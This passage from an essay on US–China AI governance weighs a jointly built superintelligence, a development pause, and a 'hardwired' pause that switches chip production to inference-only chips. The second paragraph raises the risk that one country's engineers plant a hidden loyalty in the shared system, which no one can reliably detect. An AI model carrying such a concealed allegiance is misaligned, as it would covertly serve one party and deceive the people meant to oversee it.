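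Once such a system existed, neither country would control the resources, so no separate promise between them would need enforcing. OscarD points out that the countries might have to build something similar anyway to enforce a different kind of deal. He admits that the idea is far outside what governments would now consider, but doubts that it is much less feasible than dividing future resources by treaty.

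The proposal moves the enforcement problem to an earlier date. Until the joint system was finished, either country could be building its own, so they would need the same inspections that any other agreement would. Each would also have to check that the other's engineers had not given the system a hidden loyalty. No one has a dependable way to do that, and a country that succeeded in planting one would get everything.

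Michael Dickens's alternative, an agreement not to build superintelligence yet, would let the two countries decide later what a superintelligence should do. The agreement avoids relying entirely on one design, but it needs enforcement for as long as the pause lasts, because either side could resume development at any time.

In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday describe a "hardwired" pause of about ten years, which they proposed with colleagues in October 2026. The pause is meant to make restarting slow and visible. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. The older chips would gradually go out of use.

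This is almost a physical version of a constitution that is hard to amend. A government that wanted to break the pause would have to start making a whole kind of chip again. The machines this requires are so large that each one fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the article in Mint. Other countries would probably notice and have time to respond. However, better training methods would shorten the pause by reducing the number of chips a violator needed.

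Whoever had the best models and the most chips to run them when the pause began would also keep that lead for years, and nothing in the plan limits how they could use it. Rivals might reasonably ask for such limits before signing. The question hasn't come up so far because neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI development through regulation.
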